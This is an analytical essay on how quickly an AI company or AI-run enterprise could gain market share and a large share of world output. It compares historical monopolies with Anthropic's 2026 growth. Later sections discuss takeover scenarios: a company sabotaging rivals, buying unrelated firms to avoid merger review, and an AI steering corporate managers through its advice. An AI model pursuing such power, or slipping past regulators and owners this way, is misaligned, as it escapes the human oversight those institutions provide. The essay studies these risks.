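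Chips may be the first shortage to matter. The calculation has only 71 industries, so it groups the most advanced chips with other electronics and wouldn't show the effect of a shortage of ASML's machines. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth passes 30% a year if the hardware to replace one worker costs less than $150,000 × *s*^(10/7), where *s* is the share of output that the economy saves. At their estimate of $15,000 per worker, saving 20% is enough. If a shortage doubled the price, the economy would have to save 32%. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* predicts that technology will bring hardware prices down, though it acknowledges that demand could drive them up. Anthropic's third quarter suggests that a shortage can raise prices well before automation is complete.

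Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, question whether AI will remove the labour shortage so completely. They argue that tasks depend on one another, so the slowest-improving ones hold back total output. In their account of American growth, freezing the set of automated tasks would have slowed productivity growth dramatically, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. For example, if connecting a power station still requires scarce electricians or a planning officer's approval, more robots won't speed up the connection. The objection is convincing for partial automation. The calculations begin only once no such tasks are left, so it doesn't refute them, but it suggests that this point may come much later than the first impressive robots.

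The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) adds that if owners kept spending all their income on more capital, production would outrun what people wanted to buy and profits would collapse. This problem is more serious for an AI-run enterprise, which needs customers, than in the LessWrong calculation, where an imaginary planner decides what to build regardless of demand.

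### Why a small firm can outrun the economy

A single firm can grow much faster than the economy's capital because it can buy or rent what others have already built, as Anthropic did with SpaceX's chips. A firm with 1% of an economy's machines can triple its stock by acquiring another 2%, but a firm with 40% can't triple unless someone builds more. Physical supply therefore slows a small firm mainly through higher prices and waiting lists, and only later through how fast the world can make machines.

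Starting small also delays growth by years rather than decades. In a simplified version of the LessWrong model, investors put a fixed share of national output each year into automated factories that reinvest everything they produce. Investing 13% doubles total output in about five years, while investing 0.1% doubles it in about twelve. In the United States, 0.1% is around $30 billion a year, less than half of what Anthropic has committed to pay by September 2027. But this result assumes that the factories can run without people and that suppliers keep selling them copper, chips and land as they grow.

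## How fast market share changes hands

A firm can grow very fast without gaining market share or power over its customers. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a survey of business AI by an investor in Anthropic, puts companies' spending on AI at $177 billion, more than four times the level of a year earlier. A supplier whose sales quadrupled in that time lost a little market share, and its customers could still buy from other suppliers.

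Market share gives a firm power when other people have to adapt to it, even if the product earns nothing. In an April 1996 memo, Microsoft executive Brad Chase wrote of the company's web browser, "This is a no revenue product, but you should worry about your browser share". He wrote that the industry would ignore Microsoft's technical standards if too few people used its browser. The US Department of Justice later used the memo as evidence.

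A firm can gain share by creating a market, taking customers from rivals, or buying the rivals. A firm that creates a market has all of it until others enter, but the market is small at first. Taking customers means persuading them one at a time. A firm that buys a rival usually gets its customers too.

Suppose a firm's sales grow by a factor *g* each year and its rivals' combined sales by a factor *h*. If *s* is the firm's share and *s*₀ its share at the start, then after *t* years

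*s*/(1 − *s*) = *s*₀/(1 − *s*₀) × (*g*/*h*)^*t*

If *g* is three times *h*, a firm with 10% of the market has 25% after one year, 50% after two and 90% after four. Share therefore also follows an S-curve, and changes fastest near 50%.

A firm can gain share more easily when its market is growing. In a market that doubles in a year, a firm with 5% can reach nearly a third by winning 60% of the new sales, without taking any existing customers from competitors. The world economy is growing at about 3% a year, so a firm that won every dollar of that growth would gain only about three percentage points a year. To go faster, it would have to take existing sales from others or make the economy grow faster.

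### Standard Oil

John D. Rockefeller founded Standard Oil in Cleveland in 1870, when it had about 10% of American oil refining. By 1873 it had a third and had bought 21 of the 26 other refining firms in the city, according to MasterResource, a site sympathetic to the company. Most of these deals took place within about six weeks in early 1872. By the end of the decade, its share was 90%. It gained an average of nine points a year, but much of the rise to a third came in those six weeks.

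Historians disagree about why so many refiners sold. Vernon, in *The Standard Oil Story*, emphasises efficiency, estimating that Standard's output rose about twentyfold between 1865 and 1872 and that its costs could have fallen by more than 85%. Others emphasise the railroads. Standard received rebates on its shipments from 1868, and in some later years also "drawbacks", payments on oil its competitors shipped (Crane, *Were Standard Oil's Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?*). The journalist Ida Tarbell wrote that Rockefeller used secret railroad contracts to force Cleveland's refiners to join or sell (*The Rise of the Standard Oil Company*, a chapter of her history published by The Observatory).

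*Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"* (Granitz and Klein, 1996) argues that the railroads helped Standard because it policed their agreement to fix the price of carrying oil. Each railroad was tempted to undercut the others, so Standard moved its shipments between them to keep each at its agreed share. In return, the railroads helped Standard acquire refineries and kept new ones out. *Rethinking the Economic Basis of the Standard Oil Refining Monopoly* (Priest, 2012) calls this the dominant theory.

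Efficiency explains fairly well how Standard became the largest refiner. It explains the threefold rise in Standard's share by 1873 less well, because the company's costs can't have improved that much in a few weeks. Pressure from the railroads fits the timing better, though refiners with higher costs would also have had more reason to accept an offer.

Rockefeller's critics also accused him of selling below cost until his rivals went bankrupt. McGee (1958), in *Predatory Price Cutting*, doubted that Standard had made systematic use of this method. A firm with three-quarters of the market that sells at a loss loses $3 for every $1 its rivals lose, and their refineries are still standing when the price war ends. Buying them is usually cheaper, and Standard bought more than a hundred refiners. (The threat of a price war may still have lowered the price they accepted.)

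### Netscape, Internet Explorer and Chrome

In January 1996, Netscape's Navigator had over 80% of web browser use and Microsoft's Internet Explorer about 5%. By late summer 1998, each had around half. These estimates come from the findings of the court that tried Microsoft for monopolisation, published by the US Department of Justice (2006). They imply that Internet Explorer gained about 17 percentage points a year.

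Microsoft improved Internet Explorer until, by late 1996, the average user could not see much difference between it and Navigator. It also included Internet Explorer with Windows at no extra charge. The court thought these steps helped, but that they could not by themselves explain such a fast change in market share. Microsoft had also made deals that restricted how internet access providers could promote or distribute Navigator.

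According to HackerNoon's *The Effect of Microsoft's Actions in the IAP Channel*, a reprint of part of the findings, Internet Explorer's share rose ten percentage points from January 1997 to August 1998 among customers of access companies without restrictions, or six points a year. Among customers of AOL and CompuServe, which had the strictest restrictions, it rose 65 points, or 41 a year. AOL's customers may have been less experienced and readier to use whatever browser came with the service, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

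Internet Explorer gained much of its share from people who were new to the web. In the last six months of 1997, 57% of new users chose it and 39% chose Navigator, although Navigator still led in total use. Microsoft followed its share of new users closely because a product's overall share gradually moves towards that level. One of Microsoft's internal models predicted that Internet Explorer would have 60–68% of use by early 2001, and by about 2003 it had roughly 95%.

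Google released Chrome in September 2008. The web-traffic firm StatCounter found that Chrome passed Internet Explorer in May 2012, when each had just under a third of worldwide use. Chrome had gained about nine percentage points a year, half as fast as Internet Explorer had risen. More people were already online by then, and most of them had to download Chrome onto a computer that already had a working browser. Google could advertise Chrome on the world's most visited search page, and Microsoft had made it easier to win users from Internet Explorer by releasing no major new version between 2001 and 2006.

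### Anthropic overtakes OpenAI

Share has moved much faster between the two leading AI companies. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 2.6 times its level a year earlier, according to *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. That implies Anthropic had 26% of the two companies' combined revenue in the third quarter of 2025. Its share was 45% in the first quarter of 2026 and 63% in the second, when it passed OpenAI for the first time (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026)). Anthropic therefore gained 37 percentage points in nine months.

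These are shares of the two companies' combined revenue, not of the whole AI market, and the companies use different accounting methods. Raising OpenAI's revenue by 40% to correct roughly for the accounting difference puts Anthropic's share at about 20% in the third quarter of 2025 and 55% a year later. The correction lowers Anthropic's share in both quarters but barely changes its gain over the year.

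| Case | Share at start and end | Period | Points gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil, US refining | 10% to 90% | 1871–79 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, browser use | 5% to 50% | Early 1996 – late summer 1998 | 17 |
| Internet Explorer at AOL and CompuServe | 22% to 87% | Jan. 1997 – Aug. 1998 | 41 |
| Chrome, browser use | 0% to just under 33% | Sept. 2008 – May 2012 | 9 |
| Anthropic, combined revenue with OpenAI | 26% to 63% | Q3 2025 – Q2 2026 | 49 |

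Anthropic gained so fast mainly because the market was growing so fast. It took about 72% of the revenue that it and OpenAI added over the year to the third quarter of 2026, but OpenAI's revenue also rose. Much of Anthropic's growth came from customers it already had. Sacra, a research site for investors, puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending around nine times as much as a year earlier. Some may have moved money from OpenAI, but most of the money must have been new to both companies.

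Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's around the beginning of April 2026, earlier than Epoch AI's estimate of August. Epoch AI had fitted a growth factor of 10 a year to Anthropic's revenue and 3.4 to OpenAI's. A small change in either factor can move the crossing date by months, and Epoch AI's range ran from February 2026 to April 2027.

Anthropic's share then stopped rising. It was still 63% in the third quarter, when the company took 62% of the additional revenue. Further gains will be harder if the market slows. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that AI spending by Ramp's customers rose only 1.65% in October. At that pace, spending would grow about 1.2× a year, and a supplier that wanted to grow much faster would have to take business from competitors.

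### What slows or reverses a gain

Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers in April, according to Ramp data in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). OpenAI recovered quickly, and Ramp's data showed it regaining ground by August (Kitson, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, 2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the recovery to competitive new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on agents.

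This recovery was expensive. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue (Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Much of that money probably paid for research rather than discounts, but few companies could have kept competing with losses that large. Google, Amazon and Meta could do so for longer because their other businesses make large profits. Mauboussin and Callahan suggest that some of the AI industry's huge capacity announcements were meant to deter competitors. Such announcements are unlikely to deter rivals that can pay for their own expansion out of profits.

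Competition also limited how much Standard Oil could charge, even with its large market share. The Observatory's *The Price of Oil*, another chapter of Tarbell's history, describes how the company made large profits in 1876–77 after a round of consolidation, until competitors returned and prices fell. It tried to repeat this in 1880 and failed. Standard kept most of its share for another two decades, partly because it accepted that high prices would attract competitors. According to FEE, a free-market advocacy group, its share peaked at 90% in 1899 and then declined steadily. A common estimate for 1911 is 64%, so Standard lost about two points a year, much more slowly than it had gained them.

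Switching costs, the money and trouble it takes a customer to change suppliers, protect a leader from challengers. They are one reason Internet Explorer did much better among new users than among people who already had Navigator. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that Anthropic's coding agent is now built so deeply into customers' software and compliance procedures that a better rival model would not dislodge it. So far the evidence is mixed. Anthropic kept its share of revenue in the third quarter, which fits PitchBook's argument, but individual programmers can still switch easily.

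Antitrust action has been much slower than the gains it was meant to undo. The American government sued Standard Oil in 1906, and the Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911, about three decades after the company had reached a 90% market share. The case against Microsoft began sooner, in May 1998, less than two and a half years after Internet Explorer had started to overtake Navigator. The trial ended in June 1999 (US Department of Justice), but Microsoft and the government did not settle until November 2001, after Netscape had lost to Internet Explorer. The case may have helped Google later by making Microsoft more careful with its next challenger, though that is hard to prove.

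A company that gains 49 points of market share a year could finish taking over its market before such a lawsuit came to trial. Governments can act faster if they treat a company as a threat to national security, but they would have to recognise the threat early.

### Does AI help followers as much as leaders?

An AI-run enterprise might improve its products very quickly, but its rivals could use AI to copy them. How much market share the leader gains depends on how fast customers move to the better product and how long it stays better. While Anthropic was pulling ahead, the ratio of its revenue to OpenAI's rose nearly fivefold in nine months. Another nine months at that pace would have given it about 89% of their combined revenue instead of 63%.

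In the formula above, the ratio grows by a factor of (*g*/*h*)^*t*, where *t* is now the length of the lead. If AI made customers move twice as fast, so that *g*/*h* was squared, but also halved the time rivals needed to catch up, the leader would end up with the same share, but sooner.

The best current estimates of the lag are in months. PitchBook puts the half-life of a lead on AI benchmarks at six to twelve months. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best model anyone can download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Benchmarks probably understate the commercial lag, because a follower also needs computing power, salespeople and customers' trust.

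Microsoft took about two years to match Navigator, which Netscape had released in December 1994. OpenAI began to recover in July 2026, seven or eight months after Anthropic released the model that set off Anthropic's surge. OpenAI caught up about three times as fast as Microsoft had, and Anthropic had gained share about three times as fast as Internet Explorer did. Two cases can't establish a general rule, and some of the difference has nothing to do with AI. But they give no sign that AI has so far helped leaders more than followers.

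That could change if the leader stopped selling its best model. Rivals learn a lot from a product they can buy, test and train their own models on. An enterprise that used its model only internally and sold the finished work would give them much less to copy, but it would lose the revenue from selling the model. The leader's advantage could also grow if its AI improved its own successors faster than rivals could keep up. Neither would fully protect the leader from employees who leave or researchers elsewhere who find the same ideas.

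### Buying share

Acquisition is the quickest way to gain share because it transfers customers, employees and factories all at once. Standard Oil took over Cleveland this way, and The Observatory's *Strengthening the Foundations* describes how some 25 independent refineries in Pittsburgh dwindled to two or three in three and a half years. Mauboussin's team at Morgan Stanley found that most of the all-time leaders in sales growth also grew through acquisitions. This growth doesn't require the market to expand or customers to change their minds.

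Buying a competitor does require money. Suppose Anthropic wanted to buy OpenAI, which was raising funds in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Anthropic's cash, short-term investments and available credit in September would have covered about 12% of the price. If it paid entirely in shares, at the $1.4 trillion valuation it was seeking for its own listing, its existing owners would hold 53% of a merged company nearly twice as large, so their stake would be worth about the same as before. Acquisitions at a fair price therefore increase a company's market share without making its owners richer, though the owners may gain from having one fewer competitor.

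Owners also have to agree to sell. Five of Cleveland's 26 other refining firms had not sold to Standard Oil by 1873. Founders may refuse to sell at any price, and governments own many of the world's largest oil companies and banks. A buyer known to pay well for its competitors also gives people a reason to start new ones.

Rockefeller faced no merger review. The United States had no federal antitrust law until 1890 and did not require companies to notify the government before large mergers until the 1970s. Microsoft announced its purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard in January 2022 and took 21 months to complete it. Nvidia gave up its attempt to buy the chip designer Arm after 17 months because regulators objected. A modern Standard Oil could not buy most of its local competitors in six weeks, and probably could not buy them at all.

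An AI-run enterprise could avoid much of this scrutiny by buying firms in many unrelated industries, since regulators mostly look for mergers between competitors. It could then replace their managers with AI, as Skyfall AI has done with three small businesses. If better management doubled the value of each acquisition within a year, the enterprise could borrow against the gain and buy as much again. By repeating this, it could double its capital every year without building new factories. But the doubling is hypothetical, and once owners saw how much the enterprise could raise the value of their companies, they would demand a higher price. If several AI-run enterprises were bidding, most of the gain would go to the sellers.

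## How long it would take to gain economic power

The table below shows how many years a firm would take to reach three revenue targets under steady exponential growth. It covers a new firm with revenue of $1 million a year and a leading AI company with $68 billion, which is four times the revenue that Nolan reports for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. The targets are Amazon's current revenue and the revenue a firm would need to account for 1% and half of world output. The two world-output targets assume that value added is half of revenue, as it roughly is at Amazon.

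| Start | Target in annual sales | 1.3× a year | 2× | 3× | 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0.8 trillion (Amazon) | 51.8 years | 19.6 | 12.4 | 5.9 |
| $1 million | $2.6 trillion (1% of world output) | 56.3 years | 21.3 | 13.4 | 6.4 |
| $1 million | $128 trillion (half of world output) | 71.2 years | 26.9 | 17.0 | 8.1 |
| $68 billion | $0.8 trillion (Amazon) | 9.4 years | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
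| $68 billion | $2.6 trillion (1% of world output) | 13.9 years | 5.3 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| $68 billion | $128 trillion (half of world output) | 28.7 years | 10.9 | 6.9 | 3.3 |

The new firm takes ten years to reach $68 billion if it grows 3× a year, and 42 years if it grows 1.3× a year.

The times to reach half of world output are the least certain. An enterprise that made all its own inputs would need only $64 trillion in sales, while one that added new output instead of taking over existing production would need $256 trillion. The first case shortens the time by one doubling and the second lengthens it by one. A doubling takes one year at 2× and 2.6 years at 1.3×. The times also leave out growth in the world economy. With growth of about 3% a year, the AI company's time rises from 28.7 years to 32.5 at 1.3×, but only from 6.9 to 7.1 at 3×.

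### Which firms have grown this fast

Seven American companies grew from about $10 billion to $100 billion in revenue at a median rate of 1.3× a year, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth*. Growing from around $1 billion to $100 billion took Microsoft 28 years, Amazon 18, Google 14, Facebook 11 and ByteDance six, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch in Gradient Flow's *OpenAI’s $125B Claim*. ByteDance therefore averaged slightly more than 2× a year, though it slowed to about 1.6× after passing $10 billion.

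Nvidia more than doubled its revenue two years in a row, starting from about $28 billion. It has since more than doubled it again, reporting quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November 2026, 103% more than a year earlier. That is equivalent to annual revenue rising from about $230 billion to $460 billion. At the same growth rate, Nvidia would match Amazon's present revenue in less than ten months.

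| Growth factor | Firm | Starting revenue | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | Seven US companies (median) | $10 billion | 7–10 years |
| 2× | ByteDance | $1 billion | About 6 years |
| 2× | Nvidia | $28 billion | 2 years |
| 2× | Nvidia | $230 billion | 1 year so far |
| 3× | OpenAI | $2 billion | Nearly 3 years |
| 10× | Anthropic | $0.1 billion | Nearly 3 years |

The last two rows use run-rate revenue from the start of 2024 to the autumn of 2026. They are averages, and both companies were growing more slowly by the end.

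If a firm with $68 billion in revenue grew 3× or 10× in a year, the only precedent would be a gas trader whose prices soared. Growth of 2× a year would have a rough precedent for almost three years, until revenue reached Nvidia's $460 billion. Even growth of 1.3× a year would have no precedent beyond $0.8 trillion, because no firm has had more revenue than Amazon. Amazon took about 13 years to reach that level from around $70 billion, growing an average of 1.2× a year.

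FutureSearch assumed that each decade's companies grow about 40% faster than the previous decade's, and calculated that a leading AI company could reach $100 billion within four years. That estimate now looks slow, because Anthropic's run rate went from $1 billion to $81 billion in 22 months. But a company that grows to $81 billion at a record pace may still slow down long before it reaches $2.6 trillion.

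### How much a slowdown matters

The next table starts with the AI company at $68 billion and shows what happens if growth slows in different ways. The second row follows the path that You and Bye consider natural for a maturing industry. The third follows the milder end of the pattern in ICONIQ's data on software companies. In the last row, quarterly revenue rises by $5.4 billion every quarter, as Anthropic's did in the third quarter of 2026.

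| Growth path | Amazon's revenue | 1% of world output | Half of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× every year | 2.2 years | 3.3 years | 6.9 years |
| One year each at 3×, 2× and 1.5×, then 1.3× | 4.0 years | 8.5 years | 23 years |
| 3× at first, with the rate falling by a third at each doubling | 5.0 years | 12 years | 127 years |
| Same dollar increase every quarter | 8.5 years | 29 years | Nearly 1,500 years |

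On all four paths, the enterprise passes Amazon within a decade. The time it takes to reach half of world output varies enormously between paths, and an enterprise whose growth slowed like an ordinary software company's would effectively never get there. It would need a series of new products that each started another surge of growth, or a change in the economy that let it keep growing at a size where other firms have stalled.

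### The six-year extrapolation

The calculation by You and Bye covers the whole AI industry, not one firm. Exponential View estimated that the industry's annualised revenue was about $175 billion in June 2026. Six triplings would multiply that by 729, to almost exactly the present size of the world economy. You and Bye warn that they calculated this "very naively" and that it is "not really a reasonable forecast". They also leave open how AI revenue would translate into GDP.

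If the leading AI companies' revenue kept growing at its present rate, it would match that of the largest technology companies in one to two years. In less than four years, it would equal the amount by which the world economy now grows each year. Within six years, either this growth will have slowed or AI will have reshaped the economy.

Revenue growth has slowed since You and Bye wrote in August. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue grew at an annual rate of 2.4× from August to October. If the industry kept to that rate, the six years would lengthen to seven and a half, and at 1.3× a year they would lengthen to 25.

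### Why growth must slow unless the economy changes

Customers won't knowingly pay more for AI than they gain from it, which limits how much an AI company can earn. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated roughly how much OpenAI could earn from the products it had or would soon have. Work that people could do remotely is worth $22 trillion a year, about 20% of the value of all the world's work. If AI made that work 10% more productive and OpenAI captured 10% of the gain, it would earn $220 billion a year.

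To earn $2.6 trillion from the same share of the gain, OpenAI would have to make remote work more than twice as productive. Half of world output is almost three times the value of all remote work, so an enterprise could not earn that much by taking over people's computer work at today's prices. It would also have to do physical work, or the economy would have to become much larger. Competition would make even $2.6 trillion harder to reach, because it passes more of the gain to customers through lower prices.

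The world economy also grows too slowly to accommodate such rapid growth by one company. If the AI company tripled its revenue every year from $68 billion, its value added would rise by about $5.5 trillion in the fifth year, while the world economy currently grows by about $4 trillion a year. Other producers would have to shrink, or world output would have to grow much faster.

AI might make the whole economy grow much faster. Firms can add machines and buildings as the economy grows, but nobody can add workers at the same pace. In its review of the arguments about explosive growth, Epoch AI explains that AI able to do human work would remove this limit. A larger economy could then pay for more AI workers, who would produce more goods and research, and growth would speed up. Epoch AI puts the chance of growth of 30% a year or more this century at slightly better than even. It considers the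 best reasons for doubt to be regulation, slow automation and the difficulty of making AI do what its users want. For example, being unable to trust AI with a quarter of all tasks could plausibly prevent explosive growth if other work depended on those tasks.

Faster world growth would give the enterprise more customers, but it would also increase the output needed to reach a given share of the world economy. If the world economy grew 30% a year, a firm growing at the same rate would never gain share. A firm that tripled in size each year would need 9.0 years to get from $68 billion to half of world output, instead of 6.9. An AI-run enterprise therefore gains little relative to others from a shared boom. It has to grow faster than other firms, which may have similar AI.

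### Forethought's one-company case

Forethought describes how a single company might nevertheless outgrow the rest of the world if it automated AI research first and pulled far ahead. It could protect its lead by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. It would then have a monopoly on the best AI, but others would still own about $400 trillion of productive capital. Spending $1 trillion a year would not buy enough of that capital before a rival caught up, so the company would need robots and factories that could build more of both.

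The calculation generously assumes that the company has $1 trillion of physical capital and nine more months of monopoly. If that capital doubles every month, it grows to $512 trillion and exceeds everyone else's. For comparison, Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments up to 2045 total about $900 billion, most of which will pay to use other companies' equipment.

Forethought's author would bet against monthly doubling soon after AI can do all human work, and estimates a doubling time of about one year. Getting from $1 trillion to $400 trillion would then take

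log₂(400) = 8.6 years

even if nobody else built anything in the meantime. If the rest of the world's capital grew at 3% a year, the company would need 9.0 years. If others learned to build equally productive factories, their capital would double every year too and the company would never catch up.

Starting with $10 trillion instead of $1 trillion would save a company only 3.3 years. The length of its monopoly matters more, because its physical capital would have to double 8.6 times before it lost its lead. With a two-year lead, that means doubling every 2.8 months. The best estimates of current leads in AI range from about three months to a year.

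The company might also profit from factories it did not own. Forethought expects AI companies to sell their services to manufacturers, such as those in Germany, that already have machines and workers. If several AI companies competed for this business, the manufacturers might keep most of the gains. A monopolist could charge far more and gradually buy the factories with the profits. If it spent $10 trillion a year, it would need 20 years to buy half of the $400 trillion at today's prices, and the owners would still have to agree to sell.

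The author concluded that one company could plausibly outgrow the world but probably wouldn't. The company would need a strong monopoly, physical technology that reproduced itself very quickly, and no government intervention. A company has an advantage over a country because it can more easily refuse trades that would help others copy its technology.

The author later revised one step of the argument to consider the AI that would exist just after a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI by writing better software. Such AI would be much more capable than the first systems to match human workers, which makes very fast doubling of physical capital more plausible. The revision is fair if such an explosion happens, but slow processes such as opening mines could still prevent monthly doubling.

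### Can rivals combine in time?

How much time an enterprise has also depends on how quickly others react. The prospect of one AI company dominating the economy became a public argument in August 2026. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the company "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Sholto Douglas of Anthropic disputed this account.

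In a reply on X, Amodei wrote that AI "structurally" tends to concentrate power, because models get better as companies spend more resources on them. Publishing models for anyone to use would help somewhat but mostly shift power to whoever had the most chips. Ma (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that Amodei nevertheless thinks institutions can keep AI companies in check.

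*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, an essay responding to the dispute, argues that speed could decide whether a company becomes a hegemon, meaning one so powerful that no coalition can constrain it. A company reaches "escape velocity" if its power becomes self-sustaining before others can recognise the threat, coordinate and act. Napoleon and Nazi Germany, two of the essay's historical examples, expanded faster than their opponents could combine, then lost once their expansion slowed and unlikely allies joined forces.

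The alliance against Germany gives a rough idea of how long this can take. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States were all at war with Germany by December 1941, 27 months after the invasion of Poland. In 27 months, a firm growing at 1.3× a year becomes 1.8 times as large. At 3× it becomes 12 times as large, and at 10× almost 180 times. A firm that started at $68 billion would reach about $120 billion at the slowest of these rates, which would not cause alarm, and about $12 trillion at the fastest.

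The essay suggests that Anthropic could go from about $10 billion in revenue in 2025 to tens of trillions in less than four years. Reaching even $10 trillion in four years would take average growth of 5.6× a year. Anthropic was ahead of that pace until July 2026, but from the end of July to the end of October its revenue run rate grew from $65 billion to $81 billion, equivalent to 2.4× a year. The essay may still be right about speed, but Anthropic's current growth is well below the pace required.

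The essay interprets three developments as early resistance: Meta's price cuts, the largest AI companies' joint support for open models, and Anthropic's disputes with the American government. The price cuts are weak evidence of a coalition, since competitors cut prices whenever they lose customers to a rival, but they can slow a leader down even without coordination.

A commenter on the essay adds that copies of one company's AI could probably cooperate better with each other than with other companies' systems. If so, the leader would gain from having more copies, while a coalition would have to coordinate several different AIs as well as their owners.

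The military comparison has one serious weakness. Napoleon's enemies needed a coalition because no single country could defeat him, but a company has no army, so the government of the country where it keeps its data centres could seize them without help. The government may be able to do this as soon as it decides to, while rival companies may need years to combine.

### The consent of customers, suppliers and states

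*AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm* makes the opposing case. A leading AI company needs investors to fund it, partners to supply chips and data centres, and other firms to adapt its models to their customers' work. It also needs a legal system that enforces its contracts. Any of these could make demands or withdraw support. During OpenAI's boardroom crisis in 2023, for example, Sam Altman was able to return as chief executive only because Microsoft backed him.

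Part of this argument now looks wrong. The post questioned a forecast that the leading AI company could reach $100 billion in annual revenue by mid-2027, because competition would hold down prices and customers would be hard to win. Anthropic's annualized revenue was already $81 billion in October 2026. The argument about dependence looks stronger, since Anthropic still relies on Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX for much of its computing power. The post includes the caveat that its reasoning "increasingly breaks down" once a company has superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.

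Governments matter most, because they can overrule everyone else on the list. *AI researchers don't understand the state* criticises people who treat the future of AI as a contest between companies in which governments play no active part. A company that wanted to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI would have to gain control of every government on Earth. The post argues that forecasters who expect this should explain why governments would allow it.

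On 27 February 2026, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic, a leading AI company, designated a "supply chain risk to national security". ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty* takes this as evidence that governments will not let private companies remain independent if their technology affects military power. In its view, states are starting to capture such companies, whereas the usual fear is that companies will capture their regulators.

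The designation didn't visibly stop Anthropic's growth. Its quarterly revenue more than doubled between the first quarter and the second. According to the essay on escape velocity, Anthropic prevailed in its disputes with the government largely because its technology was indispensable. But the penalty was mild. Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer, but the government did not cut off its chips, stop its sales to other firms or seize its assets. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a government tried much harder.

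The government's ability to act may also weaken over time. Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations?* argues that states will increasingly need AI to protect them from other AI, much as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. A government can change suppliers today because the leading companies' models are fairly interchangeable. If rapid AI research turned a lead of a few months into a huge gap in ability, the army and the police might depend on one company's model to protect them from that same model. The government could still order the company to stop, but it would rely on the company's AI to enforce the order.

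A company could also keep its best AI for itself. It could then use that model without customers' consent, and might design weapons that threatened even the American military. Planned Obsolescence proposes that governments require companies to sell any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Independent inspectors would have to check that companies followed both rules. The first rule would give customers, rivals and governments access to the same AI as the company's own staff, but it would also spread dangerous abilities more widely.

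The need for others' consent therefore strongly constrains the enterprise while it has competitors of similar ability and still needs outside chips, money and customers. Most forecasts of extremely fast growth assume that some of these conditions no longer hold.

### Ways around slow human adoption

An AI-run enterprise could sell to other AI systems. An AI purchasing agent could compare a thousand suppliers overnight, test their products and sign a contract in the morning, while a human buyer takes months to hold meetings and run trials. The customer's budget would still limit sales, because the agent spends its owner's money and the owner will eventually want something in return. A careful owner would also cap what the agent could spend without approval, so the largest contracts would still have to wait for a person.

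Trade between AI-run firms could also make revenue rise much faster than output, because each resale counts again as revenue. But if the firms sold one another machines that build machines, they would add real capital without having to sell to consumers at each step. Their growth would then depend on how fast they could get metal, chips and electricity.

A firm that trades in financial markets needs no customers, sales staff or factory. The most successful hedge fund on record, Renaissance Technologies' Medallion, earned about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. At that rate, $1 million would become $10 billion in about 18 years. But Medallion's managers kept the fund at around $10 billion because larger trades would have moved prices against them. At that size, a 66% return is $6.6 billion a year, less than a tenth of Anthropic's run rate in October 2026.

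Trading is a plausible way for an AI-run enterprise to turn a small fortune into a large one, but a poor way to get from there to a large share of the world economy. An AI could probably trade profitably in more markets than Medallion did, but it would still need someone on the other side of every trade, and other investors would have AI too. To control production, the enterprise would also have to use its profits to buy companies or build factories, and would then face the sellers, regulators and construction delays it had avoided by trading.

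The fastest route is probably to act through a large existing firm, because the AI would not have to win customers, staff, licences and suppliers one at a time. An AI-run Amazon would meet the first target on its first day. If it grew 1.3× a year, it would reach 1% of world output in 4.5 years and half of world output in 19 years. At 2× a year, it would take 1.7 years to reach 1% and seven years to reach half. But taking over management would not by itself create new demand or capacity, and Amazon has been growing by much less than 1.3× a year.

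An AI might not need to own a firm if the firm's managers routinely followed its advice. The world's 500 largest companies have combined revenue of $43.1 trillion. If most of their managers relied on one AI company's model, that company's revenue would greatly understate how much production the model could influence, and the model could gain this influence as fast as managers came to trust it. Owners could drop the model more easily than they could buy back a company, but only if they noticed that its advice no longer served them and had another model that could do the job about as well.
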